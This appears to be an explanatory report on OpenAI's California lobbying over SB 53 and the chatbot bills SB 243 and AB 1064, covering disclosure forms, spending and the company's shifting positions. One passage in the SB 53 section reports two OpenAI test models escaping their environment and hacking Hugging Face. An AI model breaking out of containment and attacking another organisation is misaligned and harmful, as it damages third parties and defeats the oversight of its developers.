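# OpenAI's 2025 California lobbying on SB 53 and chatbot safety bills

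## What did OpenAI disclose about its California lobbying in 2025?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, lobbied California officials in 2025 while the state legislature was considering three bills relevant to its business. SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots (AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs), became law on 13 October, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of such chatbots, the same day, and CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) lists it as failed.

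OpenAI spent more than $155,000 lobbying California officials in 2025, up from nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year of lobbying the state, according to *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), an analysis by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. California requires organisations that lobby its officials to report how much they spend and what they lobby on, and the reports are public in the Secretary of State's Cal-Access database. CalMatters published only annual totals for OpenAI and did not name its lobbyists or lobbying firms or list the bills it lobbied on. Confirming that SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064 all appear in OpenAI's reports would require the filings themselves.

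### Who has to file, and on what forms

The rules come from the Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974 and which the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces. Under the FPPC's *Lobbying Rules*, a lobbyist employer is any individual, business or other organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm. An employee counts as an in-house lobbyist if she spends at least a third of her paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials. Time spent in meetings, on phone calls and drafting letters counts towards that third, according to Alliance for Justice's *California Lobbying Disclosure Thresholds* (2023).

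An employer with an in-house lobbyist must register with the Secretary of State within ten days of qualifying. Under the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the employer registers on Form 603 and each lobbyist files a certification on Form 604. The lobbyist also supplies a photograph, takes an ethics course and pays $50 for each year of the two-year legislative session, according to the manual's registration chapter.

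According to LegalFina's *Section § 86100*, a company that only hires an outside firm does not have to register in its own name. It must still keep records and file the same quarterly reports, so a researcher may find reports for a company that has no registration.

Companies file those reports on Form 635. According to the California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Disclosure* page, they are due one month after each quarter ends, on 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January, or the next business day if the date falls on a weekend or holiday. Newsom had decided all three 2025 bills by 13 October, but companies did not have to report their July-to-September lobbying until 31 October. Anything they did to sway him between 1 and 13 October had to be reported only in filings due at the start of February 2026. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion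 Bills*, pointed out in late September that the public could not yet see disclosures for the quarter in which lobbying had probably peaked.

Form 635 begins with the bills and agency actions that the filer "actively lobbied" in the quarter. Four lines of spending follow:

- pay and expenses for in-house lobbyists;
- payments to lobbying firms;
- meals, gifts and other benefits for officials, which the form calls activity expenses;
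- "other payments to influence", which take in overhead, support staff and campaigns urging the public to contact legislators.

The filer also reports contributions of $100 or more to state candidates and officeholders, or names the committee that has already reported them. In the sample form in the FPPC's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a care providers' association reports paying $62,021.04 to its own lobbyists, $9,000 to a firm, $12,616.80 in activity expenses and $32,919.12 in other payments, for a total of $116,556.96. The form lists five bills and one regulation but does not divide the total among them.

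Under FPPC rules, a filer lists a bill on its report only if one of its owners, officers or employees, or a firm under contract, communicated directly with an official to influence that bill or had instructions to do so. Filers leave off bills they only monitor, so if SB 53 is on an OpenAI report, the company did more than monitor it.

A missing bill number would not be conclusive evidence that a filer didn't lobby on the bill, because the manual lets filers give a specific description of an action instead of its number. Some filers' descriptions are fairly general. Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026, for example, lists eighteen bills and also lists healthcare, antitrust and artificial intelligence as subjects.

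An officer, attorney or accountant signs the form under penalty of perjury. The penalties for filing late are light, at $10 a day plus any fine the FPPC imposes if it brings a case. In recent cases over a single late report, the FPPC fined a transport workers' union $320 and the company Charlotte's Web $425.

### Positions are a separate record

Section 86116 of the Government Code, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires a lobbying report to include "a description of the specific lobbying interests of the filer" but does not require the filer to state support or opposition.

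An organisation's position on a bill has to be found in the legislature's own papers. To register a position, an organisation writes to the committee hearing the bill or sends someone to testify, and committee staff list it among the supporters or opponents in their analysis. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* lists the California State Association of Psychiatrists among the bill's supporters and reports opposition from industry groups. Committee staff wrote comparable analyses of the other two bills, including the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on SB 53 and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) on AB 1064.

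CalMatters' Digital Democracy database also collects positions from letters and testimony. Its entry for one trade association, *Computer And Communications Industry Association*, lists the group as opposing SB 1119, a later bill on companion chatbots and children.

A lack of registered opposition does not show a lack of lobbying, or the reverse. CalMatters (2025) found that the utility PacifiCorp reported more than $13.4 million in California lobbying in 2024, about thirty times its yearly average over two decades, but took no public position on any bill that year. PacifiCorp was seeking a rate increase, so bills may not have been its main concern.

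California legislators tried to narrow the gap in 2022 with SB 459, though official descriptions differ on what the bill would require. The FPPC summarised it as requiring reports to identify each bill and "the respective position advocated for". According to the legislative digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 459*, filers would identify every bill but give a position only for certain activities involving lobbying advertisements.

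Either way, the new duties do not start until a year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access, according to a California legislative analysis. Entries for the first quarter of 2026 still listed no positions.

### How to read an entry

The filings of Stack Infrastructure, a data-centre company, are a fair example of what lobbying filings disclose to the public. They appear in California Target Book's *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), a page of Cal-Access entries that mention SB 886. For January to March 2026, Stack listed four bills (AB 1577, SB 886, SB 887 and SB 978) and two subjects it had raised with the governor's office, data centres and energy infrastructure. Its lobbying firm, California Strategies & Advocacy, reported $10,000 in fees from Stack for the quarter and $37,500 cumulatively.

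Stack lobbied on SB 886 and paid the firm $10,000. We don't know how much of that went toward SB 886, or whether Stack wanted the bill passed, amended or defeated. Amazon, the environmental law group Earthjustice and the Utility Reform Network, which represents ratepayers, also listed SB 886 that quarter without stating a position, and they probably didn't all want the same outcome.

A search by bill number can also return reports about an older bill, because filers leave out the legislative session and numbers repeat from session to session. The FPPC's sample form, for example, lists an "SB 243" six years before the chatbot law of that number.

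California does not require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff members they met, or employers to say which lobbyist worked on which bill, as CalMatters noted in its study of 2024 spending. Reading OpenAI's reports in full would show which bills it listed, what it paid and whom it hired, but not what anyone asked for in a meeting.

### How OpenAI's total compares

By the standards of Sacramento, $155,000 is very little. The CalMatters analysis gives these figures for state lobbying by companies with a stake in AI:

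| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | nearly $140,000 (first year) | more than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | none reported | more than $200,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | less than in 2025 | $300,000 (a record for the firm) |
| Google | $10 million | more than $3.5 million |
| Meta | less than in 2025 | at least $4.6 million (its highest year) |

Meta spent about 30 times as much as OpenAI on California lobbying in 2025, and Google more than 20 times as much. Anthropic, a smaller rival that reported lobbying in the state for the first time that year, also spent more than OpenAI. OpenAI's spending rose about 10% from 2024, so the filings show no surge in spending in response to the 2025 bills. The Western States Petroleum Association paid a single lobbying firm $90,410 in the first three months of 2026, more than half of what OpenAI reported for all of 2025. Clients across the state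 paid lobbying firms more than $91 million in the last quarter of 2025, excluding the wages of in-house lobbyists, according to Capitol Weekly's *Q4 2025 spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million* (2026).

The table's comparison is rougher than it looks because when a company pays a trade group to lobby, both report the money, and CalMatters could not reliably separate such payments from others. In 2024 Google sent $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which reported nearly $7.4 million in all. The trade group therefore spent most of Google's $10 million that year, during a fight over AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism.

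A small total also doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. Beyond registered lobbyists, an employer has to count only the pay of staff who spend at least 10 percent of their paid time in some month on influencing state decisions. A senior executive who spends one working day in a month lobbying the governor's office falls below that threshold, so her salary isn't counted. Yet for a company as prominent as OpenAI, that day could matter more than a year of retainers. The bill list would cover such a meeting if it was about a bill, but the dollar total would mostly leave it out.

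Only part of the modest $155,000 total went to SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064, and the size of that part is unknown. OpenAI also had other business in Sacramento. On 8 December 2025, its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a legislative panel that the state should not make AI developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

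### What the total leaves out

The largest omission from OpenAI's disclosures on these bills is probably lobbying by trade associations. OpenAI belongs to TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies and files its own reports. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Lima-Strong's review of state filings. CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, reported $40,000. All four lobbied on SB 243 and AB 1064, along with many other bills.

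TechNet alone reported spending more in six months than OpenAI did in twelve. It also spent about $10,000 on digital advertisements against AB 1064. On the other side, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported spending over $94,000 for the half-year on AB 1064 and other bills, and Tech Oversight California reported $1,500.

How much of TechNet's lobbying to attribute to OpenAI is a matter of judgment, and the filings provide little evidence. TechNet reports its total spending without dividing it among its members or identifying what each one wanted. Form 640, the attachment for other payments, requires government agencies to itemise the dues they pay to groups that lobby heavily, but has no matching line for companies' ordinary dues. TechNet also represents firms whose interests differ from OpenAI's. Its $200,000 therefore shouldn't be added to OpenAI's spending, though OpenAI's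 $155,000 isn't the full cost of lobbying on behalf of companies like it.

The disclosures leave out federal lobbying because the Political Reform Act covers only state government. In an example from the FPPC's manual, a client pays a firm $50,000, of which $15,000 is for lobbying the legislature, $10,000 is for lobbying Congress on a similar bill and $25,000 is for a lawsuit. The firm reports only the $15,000.

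OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, spent $920,000 on in-house federal lobbying between July and September 2025, according to the legislative data service Legis1. That is nearly six times its California total for the whole year.

Spending on ballot measures is reported separately from lobbying, in campaign-finance filings. In January 2026 the same operating company filed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign disclosure form that links it to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a ballot committee it sponsors. The committee's spending does not count toward a lobbying total.

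In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI stated that it had given nothing to candidates, campaigns or super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums for election spending) and had no employee-funded committee of its own. It said employees were free to donate in a personal capacity. If an OpenAI executive gives to a political group, the donation is recorded under the executive's name and does not appear in the company's lobbying reports.

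California also tracks "behested payments", which a company makes to a charity or other nonprofit at an official's request. CalMatters counted 34 by Meta in 2025, worth $1,245,000. It also found one by Google, for $10,000, at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. It mentioned none by OpenAI.

### The $1.7 million figure

A much larger figure, $1.7 million for the first half of 2025, also needs checking. It is attributed to the Tech Oversight Project, the parent of Tech Oversight California and an advocacy group that wanted AB 1064 signed.

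The figure cannot be OpenAI's own reported lobbying in California. It is more than ten times what CalMatters found for the company for the whole year, and a revision to a quarterly report is unlikely to account for the difference.

The figure could be for federal lobbying, since the amount is roughly the right size. The $920,000 that Legis1 reports is for the third quarter, outside the period in question, so it neither confirms the figure nor rules it out. If the figure is federal, OpenAI's first two federal reports of 2025 should average $850,000 each, which anyone can check by adding them up. Even if they do, the money paid for lobbying in Washington, not for lobbying on SB 53 or the chatbot bills.

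The remaining possibility is that the $1.7 million is a combined sum for several organisations. Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* (2025) put Sacramento lobbying by "Big Tech companies and their associations" at $2.5 million or more for those six months. That total is plausible given what Meta and Google reported for the year, and the $1.7 million could be part of it. OpenAI's share would then be small, since the company reported only about $155,000 in twelve months.

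## What did OpenAI say and ask for on SB 53?

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to count AI companies as compliant with California's safety rules if they signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the agency, so under its proposal the state's rules would have added almost nothing to its obligations. OpenAI did not mention SB 53, the main bill the request would have affected. A year later OpenAI said it supported the law and asked California to make it stricter.

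### What the law requires

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his tougher AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to OpenAI and other "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

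- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors.
- Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
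- Developers may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel.
- The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring such a case.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

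SB 53 mostly lets companies choose their own safety measures, but requires them to disclose those measures and follow them. Wiener presented this as a modest step. A release from his office described it as writing into law the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already made.

### What legislators cut in September 2025

SB 53 was stronger over the summer than after its latest amendments, dated 5 September. For a hearing on 11 September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how legislators had narrowed the bill since the committee first passed it 10–0.

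| Provision | Earlier version | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
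| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Changing which developers are covered | Attorney General could do so by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

Legislators also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill, simplified the disclosures and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They excluded some harms from the definition of catastrophic risk, such as those from information that was already public, and barred cities and counties from writing their own rules on the subject.

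Committee staff attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" without saying whose. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the tech industry. Neither account is evidence that OpenAI obtained any particular amendment. OpenAI stood to benefit from the removal of audits and the lower penalty, as did every other large developer. The higher revenue threshold did not help OpenAI because it earned billions of dollars a year.

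### The letter of 11 August 2025

The best evidence of what OpenAI wanted is a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged California to avoid rules that duplicated or contradicted those of other democratic governments. He proposed two ways for a developer to comply with state law.

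The first was to sign "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps makers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. The second was to enter a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane gave the example of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with companies.

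Either would have been enough, and OpenAI was well placed for both. Lehane wrote that the company had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and that it had formally committed to working with CAISI to test its models' national security capabilities. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI said it had signed the code.

If Newsom had agreed and legislators had written the proposal into SB 53 as Lehane worded it, OpenAI would have counted as compliant from the day the law took effect. If it later failed to publish a framework or report an incident, the Attorney General would have had a hard time suing, because signing the EU code would have been enough to satisfy the state. If OpenAI broke the code, enforcement would have been up to European officials, who have no duty to protect Californians. The CAISI route was even looser, since CAISI is not a regulator and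 a company can leave a voluntary agreement. Lehane may have had in mind a narrower exemption, with conditions to be worked out later, but he didn't propose any conditions.

Critics of the letter also pointed out that SB 53 contained duties the EU code lacked. The bill required large developers to publish safety documents, whereas the code requires publication only where it is necessary to assess or reduce certain risks, which leaves companies room to argue that it isn't. A developer could therefore have met the European standard while disclosing less to the public than SB 53 required.

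OpenAI's case against duplication had some merit, because describing the same safety work in several formats and to several deadlines takes up a company's time without making anyone safer. Its post warned that about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year could produce a "patchwork". Lehane also argued that states cannot carry out testing that depends on sensitive information and national security expertise, and that Chinese developers would ignore state laws that burdened their American competitors.

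But these arguments don't apply well to SB 53. The bill didn't require California to test any models. And if the EU code already imposed similar requirements, as Lehane wrote, complying with SB 53 should have cost OpenAI little extra.

Lehane's concern for start-ups in the letter is also hard to connect to the bill. He asked the state to exempt smaller developers and warned against a liability regime that would push them out of California. He compared the danger to the effects of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI blamed in its post for making housing much harder to build. SB 53 already excluded companies that weren't training very large models, and even before the September amendments, its main duties applied only above $100 million in revenue.

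### How much of the request reached the law

The final text includes a provision similar to a small part of OpenAI's idea. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal standard then counts as compliant with those rules.

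The conditions are much stricter than the ones Lehane proposed. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or tougher, and the developer has to meet it, not just sign up to it. Failing to meet the federal standard is a violation of SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying. The alternative covers only incident reports, so a developer still has to publish its framework and protect whistleblowers. It does not extend to the EU code. Large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, but following such a standard does not exempt them from any of the law's requirements.

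When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, OpenAI told reporters it was pleased that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, which it called the most effective approach to AI safety. It was probably referring to this clause. OpenAI welcomed the part of SB 53 closest to its request but did not endorse the rest.

### Was OpenAI an opponent of the bill?

Reporters have often described OpenAI as opposing SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a law that OpenAI "once fought". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against it, citing a TechCrunch article from the day Newsom signed the bill.

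The legislature's record doesn't show that OpenAI formally opposed SB 53. In the analysis for the 11 September hearing, committee staff listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents, but didn't include OpenAI on either list. TechNet, a trade association to which OpenAI belongs, took the position "oppose unless amended", as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The lists also wouldn't include a letter sent only to the governor, and OpenAI addressed its letter to the governor.

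TechNet's position differed from OpenAI's. The three associations objected to the bill's focus on large developers, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Lehane, by contrast, had asked California to exempt small developers. The associations also wanted at least 60 days for companies to correct violations, more flexible incident deadlines and no special whistleblower rules for AI, none of which Lehane had requested.

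In writing, OpenAI asked for an exemption from SB 53, so calling it an "opponent" of the bill overstates its written position. The word does fairly describe the effect its proposal would have had, since SB 53 would have stopped binding the company in practice. OpenAI's lobbyists may have gone further in private, but its lobbying reports would not show it.

### The subpoena to Encode

OpenAI also sought information about SB 53 from Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that was one of the bill's sponsors. Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's plans to restructure. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena demanded his private communications about SB 53, among other things. Calvin accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext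 to intimidate its critics while the bill was still under debate.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group involves itself in a lawsuit. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk.

That explains why OpenAI might ask about Encode's donors. It explains less well why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill that had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. The demand doesn't prove an intent to intimidate, because lawyers often ask for more than they need. But answering a subpoena from a company of OpenAI's size is expensive for a small organisation, whatever the motive. OpenAI's lobbying reports wouldn't show any of this.

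### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

OpenAI spent much of 2025 arguing against separate state rules. In a LinkedIn post, Lehane suggested that the company favoured a federal moratorium on such rules, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI laws.

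By May 2026 OpenAI had changed its plan. Lehane told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that the company wanted big states to pass similar laws until they amounted to a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named the elements states should copy: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. California had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. Lehane praised Illinois for requiring outside verification.

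Lehane still made some of the 2025 argument. He warned of a patchwork of state rules and wanted federal experts to handle national security risks and highly technical reviews. But OpenAI had come to accept binding state rules, provided that the states wrote much the same ones.

Then, in July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, though according to Constantin, California's rules did not require it to. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The summer version of the bill might have covered the attack, because some of its incident categories did not depend on actual harm.

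On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, leaving little time to act on it that year.

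On 9 September the company endorsed four California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open*, gave a reason for each:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI preferred a federal system but said California could help establish one in the meantime.
- AB 1405 creates registration, independence and accountability rules for AI auditors.
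- AB 1864 makes gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards, as a physical barrier to AI-enabled biological attacks.
- SB 1119 covers children's use of companion chatbots.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and said it had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. OpenAI's 2026 statements do support the bill, but the September 2025 analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters and does not list OpenAI.

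OpenAI's endorsements also came after all four bills had passed the legislature, so its announcement could influence only Newsom. He signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and AB 1864 three weeks later, as announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). OpenAI risked little by announcing support at that stage, though it did go on record in favour of outside audits.

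Critics suspect a commercial motive in the August request. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that big companies like OpenAI may be able to afford new safeguards that their competitors cannot. OpenAI had made the same point about compliance costs a year earlier, when it argued for sparing small developers. It had also begun paying for stronger monitoring and security before asking California to require them, so a mandate would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival that had not yet started.

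Lehane answered in September that frontier safety rules should apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories. If California kept SB 53's thresholds, most start-ups would be exempt and the extra cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest competitors.

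## What did OpenAI say and do on the chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064?

OpenAI praised SB 243, the milder of the two chatbot bills, after Newsom signed it. Its position on AB 1064, which would have banned many chatbots for children, is less clear. OpenAI was not among the bill's registered opponents in April 2025 and did not sign the trade groups' request for a veto that September, but the office of the bill's author accused the company of lobbying against it. By August 2026 OpenAI was backing SB 1119, which revived parts of AB 1064 but not the ban.

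### What each bill required

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064. They supported each other's bills and, according to Lima-Strong, welcomed the idea of Newsom signing the bills together.

SB 243 covers users of all ages. It mostly requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. AB 1064 went further but covered only under-18s. It would have barred companies from offering them a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarises SB 243 as enacted, and the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarises the final text of AB 1064.

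| | SB 243 (law) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations | Simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| Main duty | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled; keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Do not offer the chatbot to children unless it is not foreseeably capable of the listed harms |
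| Extra rules for minors | Break reminders at least every three hours; reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | The whole bill concerned minors |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are minors | The same until 2027; after that, everyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The Attorney General and private lawsuits |

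AB 1064's list of harms included encouraging a child towards self-harm, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating. It also covered unsupervised mental health therapy, encouragement to break the law or hurt others, and erotic conversation. Under the bill, a chatbot could not prioritize validating a child's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety, or prioritize engagement over the other safeguards.

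OpenAI had a direct stake in that list. Committee staff wrote that the bill's definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate lasting relationships, and gave as an example the version of ChatGPT that allegedly coached Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI.

### How SB 243 lost the child-safety groups

SB 243 started out much stricter. The April version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or urging people to use them more. Companies would also have had to remind every user, adult or child, that the chatbot was not human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards. Third-party auditors would have checked compliance.

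In July the bill still required reminders for all users and limited manipulative ways of keeping them engaged, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). By 4 September legislators had narrowed the general duty to cases where a reasonable person would be misled, according to the Legislature's next analysis. The final law does not require audits or limit rewards, and it exempts video-game characters and stand-alone voice devices.

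Legislators seem to have dropped the audit requirement because of industry lobbying. TechNet told them in 2026 that they had removed it "following industry engagement" over compliance costs and the risk of exposing proprietary information. TechNet named no companies, so it is unknown whether OpenAI was involved. Two people who spoke anonymously to Lima-Strong said Newsom's office also played a role in the late amendments.

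Days before the final vote, Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243. The pediatricians warned that parents might think the law protected their children when it didn't. Other advocates objected that the rules for minors apply only when a company has "actual knowledge" of a user's age, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). This is a weakness, because a company can reduce its duties to minors by not finding out how old its users are. However, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, thanked Newsom for signing the bill and called it an important first step.

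As child-safety groups dropped their support for SB 243, two trade associations that had opposed both bills, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, came to prefer it to AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich, the Chamber of Progress's chief executive, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable" in an article where he also attacked AB 1064. The amendments had made SB 243 cheaper to comply with, and supporting it let the associations offer Newsom an alternative to the stricter bill.

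TechNet and the American Innovators Network did not make that switch. TechNet said SB 243 had clearer rules than AB 1064 but said it still had concerns. The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 would expose small companies to speculative lawsuits.

### The case against AB 1064

Legislators also narrowed Bauer-Kahan's bill. The April 2025 version would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk, with audits, public labels and a ban on the riskiest products, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On 5 September senators removed the bill's whistleblower protections and its limits on training AI with children's data, and confined it to companion chatbots.

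CCIA, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations still asked Newsom for a veto in a letter dated 19 September (CCIA, 2025). They argued that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover almost every chatbot, since most remember earlier messages and will discuss personal matters if asked. They also said that the bill would push companies into intrusive age checks and invite lawsuits, and that keeping 16- and 17-year-olds from so much speech would violate the First Amendment.

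The associations' best argument was about flattery. They told legislators that if a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real, a good answer takes the child's beliefs into account. A rule against putting those beliefs ahead of factual accuracy could prohibit that answer.

CCIA's economic argument was much weaker. It estimated that the bill could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. CCIA assumed that the state would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits because the bill would in effect ban or tightly restrict most practical uses of AI, but a bill about children's companion chatbots was unlikely to have such a broad effect.

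The Legislature passed AB 1064 anyway, by 31–6 in the Senate and 60–8 in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it, writing that he supported its goal but feared its restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely and spot its biases and errors, which they could not do without access to it. He pointed to SB 243, which he had just signed, and promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

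On a strict reading of "not foreseeably capable", no general-purpose chatbot could pass, because makers know before release that their language models sometimes produce things they tried to prevent. But the bill applied only to chatbots with all three features in its definition, including unprompted emotional questions. A company could have turned those questions off for minors and argued that its product was no longer a companion chatbot. CCIA replied, in effect, that this would not work, because the bill did not define "emotion-based" and a court might count a chatbot asking whether a user needed anything else. Newsom's worry about a total ban was therefore reasonable for ChatGPT and less so for a plain homework tutor. Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill would have allowed educational tools.

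Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the veto. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) pointed out that Newsom's reasoning echoed the industry's. That could be because lobbying persuaded him or because he reached the same view on his own.

### What was OpenAI's own position?

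In April 2025, committee staff did not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent of SB 243. OpenAI's clearest statement on the bill came after Newsom signed it in October. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), spokesperson Jamie Radice said that by setting guardrails, California was helping to shape "a more responsible approach" to AI.

The Tech Oversight Project said instead that OpenAI had called Newsom's veto of AB 1064 "responsible". The Associated Press version is more convincing because it quotes a full sentence rather than one word. That sentence praises California for "setting clear guardrails", which describes signing a law much better than vetoing one. Newsom announced both decisions on the same day, so they would have been easy to mix up. OpenAI could have made a second statement about the veto, but a single quoted word is weak evidence for it.

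OpenAI is not named in two documents where an open opponent of AB 1064 might appear. The April 2025 committee analysis lists seven opponents, all trade or business associations, and CCIA's veto request in September names five organisations.

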